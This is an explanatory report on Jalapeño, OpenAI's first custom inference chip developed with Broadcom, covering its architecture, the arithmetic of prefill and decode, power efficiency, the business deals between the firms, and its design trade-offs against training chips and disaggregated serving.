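# Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom inference chip, built with Broadcom

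## What is Jalapeño, and what happens when a chip runs a language model?

Jalapeño is a computer chip for running large language models, the kind of AI system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom, an American company that turns other firms' chip designs into silicon and sells its own networking chips. Jalapeño is used for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. Training, the earlier step of making the model, stays on other hardware. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI had previously relied almost exclusively on Nvidia for both.

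OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño on June 24, 2026, after announcing their partnership in October 2025. OpenAI (2026) said the chip was designed from scratch for language models, not adapted from an older accelerator. An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. OpenAI already had engineering samples running in its lab at the clock speed and power it planned for production. They were running models including GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, an OpenAI model for programming. Customers were using the model at the time on hardware from Cerebras, another maker of inference chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

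The silicon worked, but nobody outside the companies could tell how well. OpenAI promised a first deployment by the end of 2026, growth to gigawatt scale over several generations of the chip, and a technical report on performance "in the coming months". It gave no memory size, clock speed or benchmark figures. It claimed performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art", but The Decoder pointed out that it did not name the rival chips, the tasks or the test conditions. Broadcom (2026) left out the word "substantially" in the summary at the top of its own copy of the release. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, made a weaker claim, rating the chip as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation or Google's TPUs in speed and efficiency, as reported by Nusca (2026) in *OpenAI and Broadcom’s AI chip has a name*. In June there were no numbers to settle which claim was right.

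The numbers came later:

- June 24, 2026: OpenAI and Broadcom announce the chip, its purpose, the working samples and the deployment date. They withhold specifications and benchmark figures.
- August 25, 2026: OpenAI publishes its first measurements in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), using three models whose weights anyone can download. The same week its engineers describe the architecture at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processors. OpenAI still plans to begin deployment by the end of the year, and has a second generation "deep in development".
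- November 18, 2026: OpenAI publishes *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, on how its AI models improved circuits in Jalapeño and in chips by AMD.

Most of what follows relies on OpenAI's August disclosures. Analysts from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis visited the lab at OpenAI's invitation and watched the benchmark runs in person, but Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) state in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI supplied all the numbers.

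### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes a long document into ChatGPT and asks for a summary. The benchmark behind the August results uses requests roughly like this, with nominally 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 1,000 of output. Software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each token's numbers pass through the layers in order, and at each one the chip multiplies them by that layer's weights.

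In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes the prompt. All 8,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on them in parallel, fetching a weight from memory once and using it for thousands of tokens. Fetching therefore takes little time compared with calculating, and the chip's computing speed limits how fast prefill runs.

In decode, the stage that writes the answer, the chip must instead produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before it. For each of the summary's 1,000 tokens, the chip must fetch weights from memory again, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, limits the speed.

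Jalapeño's specifications show how much the two phases differ. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists a peak of 13.4 petaflops (13.4 million billion operations per second) in MXFP4, a number format of about four bits per value, and a memory bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second. At four bits each, that bandwidth delivers about 31 trillion weights per second, so the chip can do about 435 operations in the time it takes to fetch one weight. A token needs only two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so each fetched weight has to be used for around 220 tokens before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A prompt of 8,000 tokens is well above that threshold. Decoding for a single user, at one token per fetch, would use less than half a percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. This rough calculation counts only the weights, but the gap is so wide that refinements would hardly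 matter.

It leaves out the KV cache. In attention, a model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, using two sets of intermediate results for each earlier token, called keys and values. The chip stores these in the KV cache because recomputing them at every step would waste a lot of work. After prefill, the cache in the example covers 8,000 tokens. By the end of the summary it covers nearly 9,000, and the chip has reread it at every step, which is part of the reason long conversations are expensive.

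Operators typically serve many users in one batch so that the chip's arithmetic units sit idle less during decode. Each fetch of the weights then produces a token for every user in the batch. But each user needs a separate KV cache, which takes up memory and bandwidth. As the batch grows, the chip produces more tokens per second in total, but each step takes longer, so each user waits longer for the next token. OpenAI presents Jalapeño as a way to reduce this trade-off between throughput and latency.

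For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, OpenAI reported a shortest time between tokens of 1.43 milliseconds and a total request time of 1.65 seconds. At that speed, a thousand-token answer takes 1.43 seconds to generate. If both figures describe the same runs, decode took about 87% of the time, even though the prompt was eight times as long as the answer. Such delays add up for agents, which are programs in which a model works through many steps and must finish each one before starting the next.

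Large models also require communication between chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up about half a terabyte at four bits per weight, according to Tom's Hardware. One Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need three chips. Three chips could read half a terabyte about 90 times a second, which would limit a user's answer to about 90 tokens per second if the model used every weight for every token. Many current models run faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Spreading the model over more chips adds bandwidth and makes room for KV caches, but the chips must then exchange intermediate results. OpenAI counts the time that processing units spend waiting for such data among the main obstacles to fast inference.

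Speculative decoding is another way to address the decode problem. A small draft model, or an extra prediction head on the large one, guesses the next several tokens. Because the guessed tokens already exist, the large model can check them all in parallel in a single pass, as in prefill. It keeps the guesses that come before the first one it rejects, so one fetch of the weights can produce several tokens instead of one. Shan and colleagues estimate that this cuts cost per token by roughly three to five times, provided the draft model delivers its guesses very quickly. Otherwise, communication takes up the time saved. Benchmarks distinguish single-token prediction (STP) from multi-token prediction (MTP), in which the system proposes several tokens at each step. Jalapeño's August results all use STP, so they don't include any gain from speculative decoding.

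Each operation in this sequence runs on the chip as a kernel, a small program that carries out one piece of the model's work, such as attention. Kernels determine how much of a chip's theoretical speed a user gets. OpenAI says each new model family on Jalapeño still requires new kernels.

### From a design to a working chip

Jalapeño is an ASIC, an application-specific integrated circuit, meaning a chip designed for one kind of work. An ASIC gives up some flexibility compared with a GPU, as TechSpot noted in June, but ASICs vary a good deal in how specialized they are. Shan and colleagues object to press coverage that described Jalapeño as specialized for OpenAI's own models. They saw it run DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, both from Chinese developers, and OpenAI's engineers also showed them the chip running the video game Doom.

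A chip does its calculations on a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a round wafer on which the factory has printed many copies. TSMC of Taiwan makes Jalapeño's die. Its machines print circuits with light and can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once. This is the reticle limit, and no single die can exceed it. OpenAI gave no dimensions in June, but Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimated the die's size from a photograph, using the standard-sized memory modules for scale. The estimate was 25.46 by 33 millimetres, or about 840 square millimetres. That is close to the limit, and Shan and colleagues later described the die as reticle-sized.

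Tom's Hardware counted six modules of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around it in the same package. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor, where many short connections can carry data in parallel. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation in systems of this kind. Even so, reading the full 216 gigabytes once takes about 14 milliseconds, roughly ten times the 1.43 milliseconds between tokens in the DeepSeek test. Answering quickly therefore requires splitting the model across chips, so that each reads only a small part of it per token.

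Tape-out is when a team sends its finished design for manufacture. Shan and colleagues date Jalapeño's to November 2025, and OpenAI says it came nine months after the initial design. One of the headline points in OpenAI's announcement describes the chip going "from design to production in nine months", but the text below it gives that as the time to tape-out. After tape-out, the factory makes samples, engineers test them, and the team usually orders a corrected version before volume production. By late August the team had spent only about three months with actual silicon, according to Shan and colleagues, so the samples in the June announcement were probably just weeks old.

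Each version of a chip's silicon is called a stepping. Jalapeño's first stepping is A0, and the factory was making a revision, B0, in August. Shan and colleagues expect B0 to do about 25 percent more work per watt than A0. They also attribute the chip's best-known specification, a peak of 13.4 petaflops, to B0, but the August benchmark results all come from A0.

Thermal design power (TDP) is the power rating engineers use to size a chip's electricity supply and cooling. OpenAI rates the Jalapeño package at 700 watts and measured a sustained draw of 550 watts or less on the workloads it tested. Nvidia's GB300, the comparison chip in two of the three tests, is rated at 1,400 watts.

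### Why energy per token matters

OpenAI prefers to compare systems by performance per unit of power rather than per chip. Shan and colleagues explain that OpenAI is currently limited by the power available to its data centers, not by its budget or floor space. A data center's power supply depends on its grid connection, cooling plant and backup generators, and an operator can add accelerators much faster than it can expand any of these. Some operators build gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for the grid.

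A watt is a joule per second, so tokens per second per watt is the same quantity as tokens per joule. A site that can supply its accelerators with 100 megawatts gives them up to 100 million joules every second. At a tenth of a joule per token, it can produce a billion tokens per second. If a new chip needs half as much energy per token, the site can produce two billion with the same power, and the operator can serve twice as many requests or charge less for each. Shan and colleagues quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying at the Computex trade show in 2026, "If you have 1 gigawatt of power, then throughput per watt is revenue".

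OpenAI's best result for Kimi K2.5 works out to about 18 tokens per joule, against 12 for the GB300, counting both prompt and answer tokens. These figures are based on the chips' rated power, but an operator has to power much more than the chips. A Jalapeño rack holds 128 chips at 700 watts each, or about 90 kilowatts in total. Shan and colleagues put the whole unit, including the network switches and a second rack of ordinary processors that run alongside, at roughly 160 kilowatts. Nvidia's systems have similar overheads, so Jalapeño may well still rank ahead, but tokens per joule of rated chip power isn't enough to calculate the output of a 100-megawatt site. SemiAnalysis calculates throughput per megawatt drawn from the utility, which is closer to the limit an operator faces.

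## How did OpenAI come to design a chip with Broadcom?

Rumours that OpenAI might make its own chips first emerged in late 2023, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. In November of that year OpenAI hired Richard Ho, who still leads its hardware work. Ho is best known for his work on Google's TPU. He spent eight and a half years at Google, ending in August 2022, and then 15 months at Lightmatter, which develops computing hardware based on light, according to The Org's *Richard Ho*. Lightmatter introduced him as one of the original architects of Google's Cloud TPU. At Google he also co-invented a method of designing chip architectures with machine learning, Data Center Dynamics reported. Earlier in his career, he worked on Anton, a family of supercomputers for simulating molecules, and co-founded a company that made tools for checking chip designs, according to Optica's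 *Richard Ho*.

Shan and colleagues say design work began in mid-2024, and count about 16 months from the team's first hires to the tape-out in November 2025. That puts the first hires around July 2024, about eight months after Ho arrived. The AI Track's *OpenAI and Broadcom Partner on $350–500B, 10 GW AI Accelerator* puts the start of development slightly earlier, 18 months before October 2025. On either account, the project is much older than the nine months given in OpenAI's announcement.

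Reports in July 2024 said OpenAI was talking to chip designers about a server chip. That October, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024) named the partners as Broadcom and TSMC. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had considered raising money for its own network of chip factories but had dropped the idea. Data Center Dynamics attributed the decision to cost and time. OpenAI would instead design a chip and have other companies make it.

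According to TechNode's (2024) summary of the report, the chip team then had about 20 members, led by Ho and Thomas Norrie, another former TPU engineer, and OpenAI had secured manufacturing capacity at TSMC through Broadcom and expected its first chip in 2026. Most of this proved accurate. The team had grown to about 40 engineers by September 2025, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a weak source that got the main news of that month wrong.

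### What a custom-chip partner does

Designing a custom accelerator involves deciding what its circuits should do and then making them manufacturable. Architects at the company commissioning the chip usually do most of the first part, choosing the number formats, the memory and the arrangement of the processing cores. Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, a description of the circuits from which others can produce a physical layout.

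Producing that layout means placing and wiring billions of transistors so that every signal arrives on time and the chip stays within its power limit. Chip engineers call this implementation, and OpenAI partly credited Broadcom's "silicon implementation expertise" for how quickly Jalapeño was developed. A custom-chip partner typically also supplies finished circuit blocks that a newcomer would need years to develop, such as the fast links that carry data off the chip. The partner helps design the package, books time at the factory and tests the chips it produces. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* describes the job as shepherding customers' chips through TSMC.

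Packaging is a large part of what Broadcom contributes. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* argues that nobody could tape out a new inference chip so quickly without a manufacturing platform already in place. Broadcom had spent a decade developing its packaging methods, much of that time on Google's TPUs. In December 2024 it introduced a platform that stacks pieces of silicon face to face and joins more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon in one package, about seven times the reticle limit. Jalapeño's package is simpler, with a single compute die and HBM.

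OpenAI could in principle have hired the people to do all this itself, but a team of 20 or 40 is small for the whole job. Broadcom spent $1.5 billion on research and development across all its businesses in a single quarter of 2025. A large chip company also buys from TSMC every year and can use its experience and circuit blocks for several customers, while a first-time designer has only one product and no record as a buyer.

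Broadcom's Hock Tan made a version of this argument in December 2025, when an analyst asked whether customers would soon take the work in-house. Tan called the idea "an overblown hypothesis" (AlphaStreet, *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). He said that silicon technology keeps changing, and that a company developing language models has to choose where to put its resources while Nvidia and other GPU sellers keep improving their products. Tan earns money from customers who agree, but Shan and colleagues note that Meta's and Microsoft's accelerator programs have yet to succeed despite a much longer effort. Meta was already a Broadcom customer, so an experienced partner evidently does not guarantee a competitive chip either.

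Google's TPU is the best evidence that the arrangement can work. Google defines the accelerator, and Broadcom helps turn it into a chip that TSMC can make. They have done this for several generations. Google trains and runs its own models on TPUs and rents them to others through its cloud service. By late 2025, Tan told investors, the chips had outside users such as Apple. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had also ordered racks of them.

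OpenAI copied this division of labour and hired people who had worked on the customer's side of it. That probably saved time, since Ho and Norrie had already built accelerators at a company that relied on Broadcom. But OpenAI still had to bring up its first chip and write the software for it from scratch, while Google had refined its TPUs over a decade with its own software and data centers around them.

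Broadcom's AI business was already large when OpenAI became a customer. Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, were customers before OpenAI. Broadcom's AI revenue grew 65% in its 2025 fiscal year, to $20 billion. In December 2025 it had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over the following 18 months. Tan attributed roughly $53 billion of that to custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs, and most of the rest was for networking equipment and optical parts. By June 2026 Tan was listing six core customers, including OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%*.

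Customers who design chips with Broadcom trade Nvidia's high margins for Broadcom's, which are lower but still high, according to Shan and colleagues. Broadcom's semiconductor division kept about 68 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs in late 2025, though Tan said the AI business has lower margins than the rest of the company.

### The $10 billion order came from Anthropic

In September 2025 many news outlets reported that OpenAI had placed a $10 billion order with Broadcom for its new chip. It had not.

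The mistake began with Broadcom's earnings call on September 4. Earlier in the year, Tan had said four prospective customers were "deeply engaged" with Broadcom in creating their own chips. The Star's *Broadcom sees strong AI growth for fiscal 2026 on new customer addition* (2025) reports that one of them had now placed a firm order, but Tan did not name the buyer. He valued the orders at more than $10 billion and said they were for "AI racks based on our XPUs".

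OpenAI looked like the obvious candidate because Reuters had linked it to Broadcom almost a year earlier and its chip was due in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* treated this as a rumour and estimated that the order could cover several million processors, while TBPN Digest stated as fact that OpenAI had signed a $10 billion deal. The reports were right that the two companies were working on a chip. ETCentric's *OpenAI Reportedly Turning to Broadcom for Custom AI Chips* (2025) described more than a year of joint work on an inference chip, which matches later accounts that work began in mid-2024.

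On October 13, the day OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership, Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor division, appeared on CNBC with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Kawwas said OpenAI was not the mystery customer behind the $10 billion order, according to Newsio's *Broadcom’s chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn’t OpenAI* (2025). He said he would love a $10 billion purchase order from Brockman, but "he hasn't given me that PO yet" (Invezz, 2025). The Next Platform, which had credited OpenAI with the order in September, pointed out that this did not strictly answer the question. A customer can agree to buy something before sending the purchase order.

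On December 11, Tan revealed that the $10 billion order came from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and was for racks of Ironwood, then Google's latest TPU. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* also identified Anthropic as the customer. The press had mistaken the order for the commercial launch of OpenAI's chip. Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth of Ironwood racks for delivery in late 2026.

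On the same call, Tan announced a fifth custom-chip customer, with a $1 billion order for delivery in late 2026. Two analysts asked whether the customer was OpenAI. "I did not answer it and I'm not answering it either," Tan told the second. The delivery date would fit Jalapeño, but that is weak evidence, as the September reports had shown.

### What the companies agreed in October 2025

OpenAI and Broadcom announced a partnership on October 13, 2025, covering 10 gigawatts of accelerators. OpenAI would design the accelerators and the systems around them, and Broadcom would help develop them and deploy the finished racks (OpenAI, 2025). Broadcom's Ethernet equipment would connect the chips within and between racks. The racks would go into OpenAI's facilities and those of its data center partners. The companies aimed to start deployment in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

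Broadcom therefore went beyond the traditional job of a custom-chip partner by selling complete racks. Buyers of complete racks have one company to hold responsible when something fails. The Next Platform noted that Broadcom now competes, awkwardly, with customers such as Arista Networks that build network equipment from its chips. Broadcom also passes on the cost of many rack parts that other companies make, so its revenue rises faster than its profit.

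*OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Broadcom's custom chips and networking equipment. The companies described the deal more cautiously. They already had "long-standing agreements" on developing and supplying the accelerators, but had signed only a term sheet for deploying the racks. A term sheet summarizes the main terms, usually before the parties negotiate a full contract, and often leaves both sides free to withdraw. OpenAI's law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), confirmed that it had advised on the development and supply agreements.

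In December analysts asked Tan how firm the 10-gigawatt agreement was, including whether it was non-binding like OpenAI's recent deals with Nvidia and AMD. Tan did not answer directly but called it "an agreement to be aligned on developing 10 gigawatts for OpenAI" between 2027 and 2029. Broadcom did not expect much from it in 2026. Tan distinguished this agreement from the chip program, which he said was at "a very advanced stage" and would have "a committed element".

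Part of the 10-gigawatt plan became firmer within six months. On Broadcom's June 2026 earnings call, Tan reported "a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027", according to AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). This covers 13% of the planned 10 gigawatts, and Tan mentioned no comparable commitment for the rest. If deployment in 2026 is small, the companies would have to install around 8.7 gigawatts across 2028 and 2029 to meet the original plan, averaging more than three times as much per year as in 2027.

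Neither company has published the contracts. The October announcement did not include a price, a minimum purchase, a penalty for delay or details of who owns which parts of the design. Ownership could matter a good deal if OpenAI wanted to take a later generation to another partner. The announcement also did not include the number of chips, which can't be calculated from the gigawatt figure because later generations may draw more or less power than Jalapeño.

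Outside estimates of the deal's value vary. The Next Platform guessed that Broadcom would take in $160 billion to $200 billion over four years. It started from the price of Nvidia systems with the same power draw and assumed that OpenAI's would be much cheaper. The AI Track put the cost at $350 billion to $500 billion.

Broadcom (2025) included the usual investor warning in its copy of the announcement, listing changes in the timing and volume of customer demand among the risks. It was more specific about Anthropic in April 2026, when it agreed to supply more TPU capacity. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes a Broadcom statement that the amount Anthropic takes is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". It is not public whether OpenAI's contracts contain a similar condition.

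## Why is it made for inference and not for training?

OpenAI wanted its own chip mainly to make inference cheaper. Richard Ho told Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, that the project began when Greg Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, decided infrastructure would be "a key differentiator" and looked for ways to lower the cost of inference. A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Leaving training to other hardware also let the engineers drop requirements that would have needed more silicon and power.

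### What training requires

Training starts much like prefill, as *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) points out. The chip runs a batch of text through the model in parallel, and the model predicts each next token. This is the forward pass. Training then adds a backward pass, which inference doesn't have. The system compares the predictions with the actual text, then works back through the layers to calculate a gradient for each weight, a number that describes how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the chips have to keep each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches that layer, or recompute them then.

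An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. A common setup takes 16 bytes per weight: two for the working copy, two for the gradient, four for a more precise master copy and eight for the two averages. Training a model with a trillion weights this way takes 16 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. That would fill the memory of about 75 Jalapeños, while three can hold the same model for serving at four bits per weight.

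Training needs a higher-precision master copy of the weights because each update is tiny. A value in MXFP4 can take only 15 levels, multiplied by a scale it shares with neighbouring values. The levels on either side of 1 are 0.5 and 1.5. Ordinary rounding discards an update of 0.001, so after a thousand such updates the weight is still 1. Developers have still moved much of training to shorter formats. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for R1's base model in eight bits, but kept master weights at higher precision. A finished model's weights don't change, so inference can store them in four bits without losing updates.

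More precise arithmetic also takes up more space on the die. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. MXFP4 values have two, while values in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, have eight, so the core of a BF16 multiplier is around 16 times as large. Jalapeño still has some high-precision hardware, including vector units for 32-bit numbers. OpenAI's engineers also described an improved BF16 multiplier at Hot Chips, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). But most of the chip's peak speed comes from a matrix engine for the short MXFP formats.

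Training and inference also use the network differently. In a large training run, groups of chips process different text and must combine their gradients before the next step, moving terabytes of data across the cluster. One slow or broken chip can hold up the entire run. Inference requests don't depend on each other in this way, so a failure affects only the requests on the chips involved. The chips serving a request still have to cooperate closely, exchanging small messages very often. Ma and Patterson explain that designers of training networks aimed for bandwidth, whereas decode benefits more from low latency.

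In general, a chip tuned for inference wastes no die area or power on features it will never use, according to All About Circuits. In Jalapeño's case, this is clearest in the published figures for the balance between computing speed and memory. Nvidia's Rubin, which handles both training and inference, peaks at 17.5 petaflops per compute die in a similar four-bit format, according to Shan and colleagues. That is 30% more than Jalapeño gets from a die of about the same size. Rubin needs 900 to 1,150 watts per die to reach that speed, and Shan and colleagues attribute Jalapeño's lower rating partly to its focus on inference.

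Jalapeño has more memory stacks per compute die than Rubin. It has six stacks of HBM4 for one die, while Rubin has eight slightly slower stacks for two. By these figures, Rubin can do roughly 1,800 operations for each byte it reads from memory, about twice as many as Jalapeño. OpenAI gave up some peak computing speed, which would have helped in training, and got more memory bandwidth relative to computing speed, which helps in decode.

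### How many requests must share each weight?

Jalapeño must use each fetched weight for around 220 tokens before computing speed becomes the limit. That threshold follows from the roofline model, which engineers use to compare a chip with the work it has to do. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak computing speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte read. A task with a low I can't reach P, no matter how many arithmetic units the chip has.

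Jalapeño's peak speed divided by its bandwidth is about 870 operations per byte. Decoding a single request takes only about 4 operations per byte, since each byte holds two 4-bit weights and each weight needs two operations. (*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives about two operations per byte, which corresponds to 8-bit weights.) If several requests share each read, the number of operations per byte rises in proportion, so the chip reaches its peak when about 218 requests (870 ÷ 4) share each read.

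| Requests sharing each read | Operations per byte | Highest attainable speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.06 petaflops | 0.5% |
| 32 | 128 | 2.0 petaflops | 15% |
| 128 | 512 | 7.9 petaflops | 59% |
| 218 | 872 | 13.4 petaflops | 100% |

Speculative decoding would lower the number of requests needed, because the threshold applies to tokens, not requests. If the model checks eight proposed tokens per request in one pass, 27 requests are enough, although some of the work goes into tokens that the model rejects.

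The KV cache raises it, because the time needed to fetch the caches grows with the batch, as Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, explained in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose a model's weights take up 300 gigabytes and each request's cache takes up one. A batch of 218 then requires 518 gigabytes of reading per step instead of 300, and the arithmetic units reach only 58% of their peak. With W bytes of weights, c bytes of cache per request and n requests, the operations per byte are:

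I = 4nW ÷ (W + nc)

This leaves out the arithmetic of attention. In the example, I reaches 870 only at about 790 requests. However large n is, I can never exceed 4W ÷ c, so if each cache is larger than 1/218 of the weights (here 1.4 gigabytes), no batch is large enough for I to reach 870. Caches easily get that large in long conversations. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the cache at long context is about as large as the weights or larger, and limits decode speed more than model size does.

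Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, because each token uses only some of the experts. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in most layers and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. If the tokens spread evenly, each of the 256 receives one token in 32, so a batch needs about 7,000 tokens before each expert's weights serve 218 of them. Even in prefill, a prompt of 8,000 tokens gives each expert only 250, which is not far above 218. This fits an observation in *FengHuang* (2025) that sparser models, which use a smaller share of their weights per token, are making prefill more dependent on memory bandwidth.

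An interactive service will therefore rarely run decode near Jalapeño's peak computing speed, but it can still mostly run prefill near that speed. According to *FengHuang*, decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill for Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models.

### One chip for every phase

Because of this gap, many operators run the two phases on separate machines, which is called prefill-decode disaggregation. A prefill machine processes the prompt and builds the KV cache, then sends the cache over the network to a decode machine, which writes the answer. OpenAI chose instead to have each Jalapeño do both jobs. The chip is also meant to run the draft model in speculative decoding.

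Disaggregation has two main benefits, according to *Crossflow* (2026). Operators can tune each pool of machines for its own phase and can buy different hardware for each. Decode also becomes steadier, because on a shared machine one user's answer may stall while the machine processes another user's long prompt. OpenAI's choice surprised Shan and colleagues, since Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain significantly from disaggregation even when both pools use the same chip.

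How much an operator gains from a split depends on the traffic. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Nvidia's serving software, Dynamo, recommends a split when prompts are more than eight times as long as answers. The median ratio in the production traffic used in the paper was about 70. OpenAI's August benchmark has a ratio of 8, which is at Dynamo's threshold, so it is a fairly easy test for a system without a split.

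*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) provides some of the best evidence against OpenAI's choice. It simulated a range of hypothetical chips within a fixed power budget. The most elaborate arrangement, which separates prefill from decode and attention from the rest of the model, delivered 1.5 to 1.8 times the throughput of an undivided system over a broad range of ratios of prompt length to answer length. Typical agent traffic fell near the middle of that range. The gain shrank to 1.27 times when prompts were a thousand times as long as answers, and when prefill was small, splitting the work was worse than leaving it undivided. But the simulation ranks the arrangements at one ratio at a time, and an operator has to buy hardware years before knowing what ratio its traffic will have.

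When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the slower pool limits the whole system. *Tropical* (2026) measured this with four machines serving prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 256 tokens. With two machines on each phase, the prefill pool could handle 2.0 requests per second and the decode pool 3.5, so the system could handle 2.0. With three on prefill and one on decode, the limits were 3.0 and 1.6, so the system could handle only 1.6. An operator would therefore choose the even split.

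If prompts become twice as long and answers stay the same, prefill capacity falls to about 1.0 request per second, and the decode machines sit idle about 70% of the time. Each request now takes two machine-seconds of prefill and about 0.6 of decode, so four machines that could switch freely between the phases would handle 4 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.5 requests per second. That is 50% more from the same hardware, if the phases don't slow each other down. A three-to-one split would handle the new traffic just as well, but the operator would have had to predict the change.

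Ramesh, Fu and colleagues (*FluidPD*, 2026) found even larger effects on service quality. They ran a small Meta model on eight workers and replayed traffic logs from Microsoft's Azure cloud at 35 requests per second. The targets were a first token within two seconds and an average of at most 100 milliseconds per token after that. The table shows the share of requests that met both targets.

| Prefill / decode workers | Conversations | Coding |
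|---|---|---|
| 5 / 3 | 98.6% | 10.4% |
| 6 / 2 | 99.7% | 74.4% |
| 7 / 1 | 8.0% | 94.0% |

Eight workers were enough for either kind of traffic, but no single way of dividing them handled both well. In practice, the mix of traffic can change within hours. On one day in May 2024, the ratio of input to output tokens in the Azure logs ranged from 17 to 49, with coding concentrated in business hours. Shan and colleagues see the same problem over longer periods, as models have moved from answering questions to reasoning at length and then to working as agents.

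Moving the KV cache is another drawback. A one-gigabyte cache takes 20 milliseconds to cross a 400-gigabit-per-second link, long enough for Jalapeño to generate 14 tokens at its fastest speed on DeepSeek. That is only about 1% of a single 1.65-second request, so the delay alone is a weak argument against moving the cache. The delay matters more for agents, which may need a transfer at every step, and for long contexts, where caches are larger. Transfers also use power and add another point of failure.

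OpenAI's engineers also argued at Hot Chips that an idle accelerator still draws power for its memory and network links, ServeTheHome reports. Jalapeño instead turns off the blocks that a phase doesn't need and leaves the cache where it is. OpenAI still has to pay for silicon that is off during much of decode, but that is a reasonable trade for a company limited more by electricity than by money.

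Ramesh and colleagues also built a system that avoids the fixed split. It switches workers between prefill and decode while they are running, without reloading the model, and passes parts of waiting prompts to decode workers with spare capacity. It raised the share of requests that met their targets by up to 47.9 percentage points over the best fixed split. This works because the workers are interchangeable. OpenAI could do something similar with Jalapeño, dividing the chips into pools in software and changing the division as traffic changes. The traffic data are therefore a strong reason to buy one kind of chip, but a weaker reason to run both phases on the same chips. Shan and colleagues accept that disaggregation can still be better where demand is large, stable and predictable.

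### Is it specialized for OpenAI's models?

In its June announcement, OpenAI called the chip "architected around OpenAI’s vision for the future of LLM inference" and said its own plans for models and software had shaped the design, but it also promised that the chip would work with all language models. TechSpot emphasized the focus on OpenAI's own needs, describing a chip that might be much more efficient on the "narrow set of workloads that matter most to OpenAI's business". Ho, however, called it "a very general purpose device", according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

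The August tests support Ho's description, at least within language models. OpenAI's engineers said they had not designed the chip together with any of the three models tested, two of which came from other developers. OpenAI says none of the three was part of the original production plan and that the team got them all running at high performance within two months. DeepSeek R1 is the strongest example, because it uses an unusual form of attention that compresses the KV cache. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no kernels of its own for this method until it ran the benchmark. They also confirmed that all three models scored about as well on a set of school mathematics problems as they do on Nvidia's chips, so the speed did not come from less accurate calculation.

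But all three models are transformers with a mixture of experts, the dominant design for large language models in 2026, so they don't show how Jalapeño would handle something very different. OpenAI also says that in internal tests the chip's advantage was larger on OpenAI's own frontier models. It attributes this to their size but hasn't published the measurements, and the chip could also suit those models better because OpenAI's plans shaped its design. The engineers also demonstrated a fluid simulation in 32-bit arithmetic, so the cores can do other work, though perhaps not efficiently. Jalapeño is therefore specialized for running language models, but there is little evidence that it is specialized for OpenAI's in particular.

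### The risks of leaving training out

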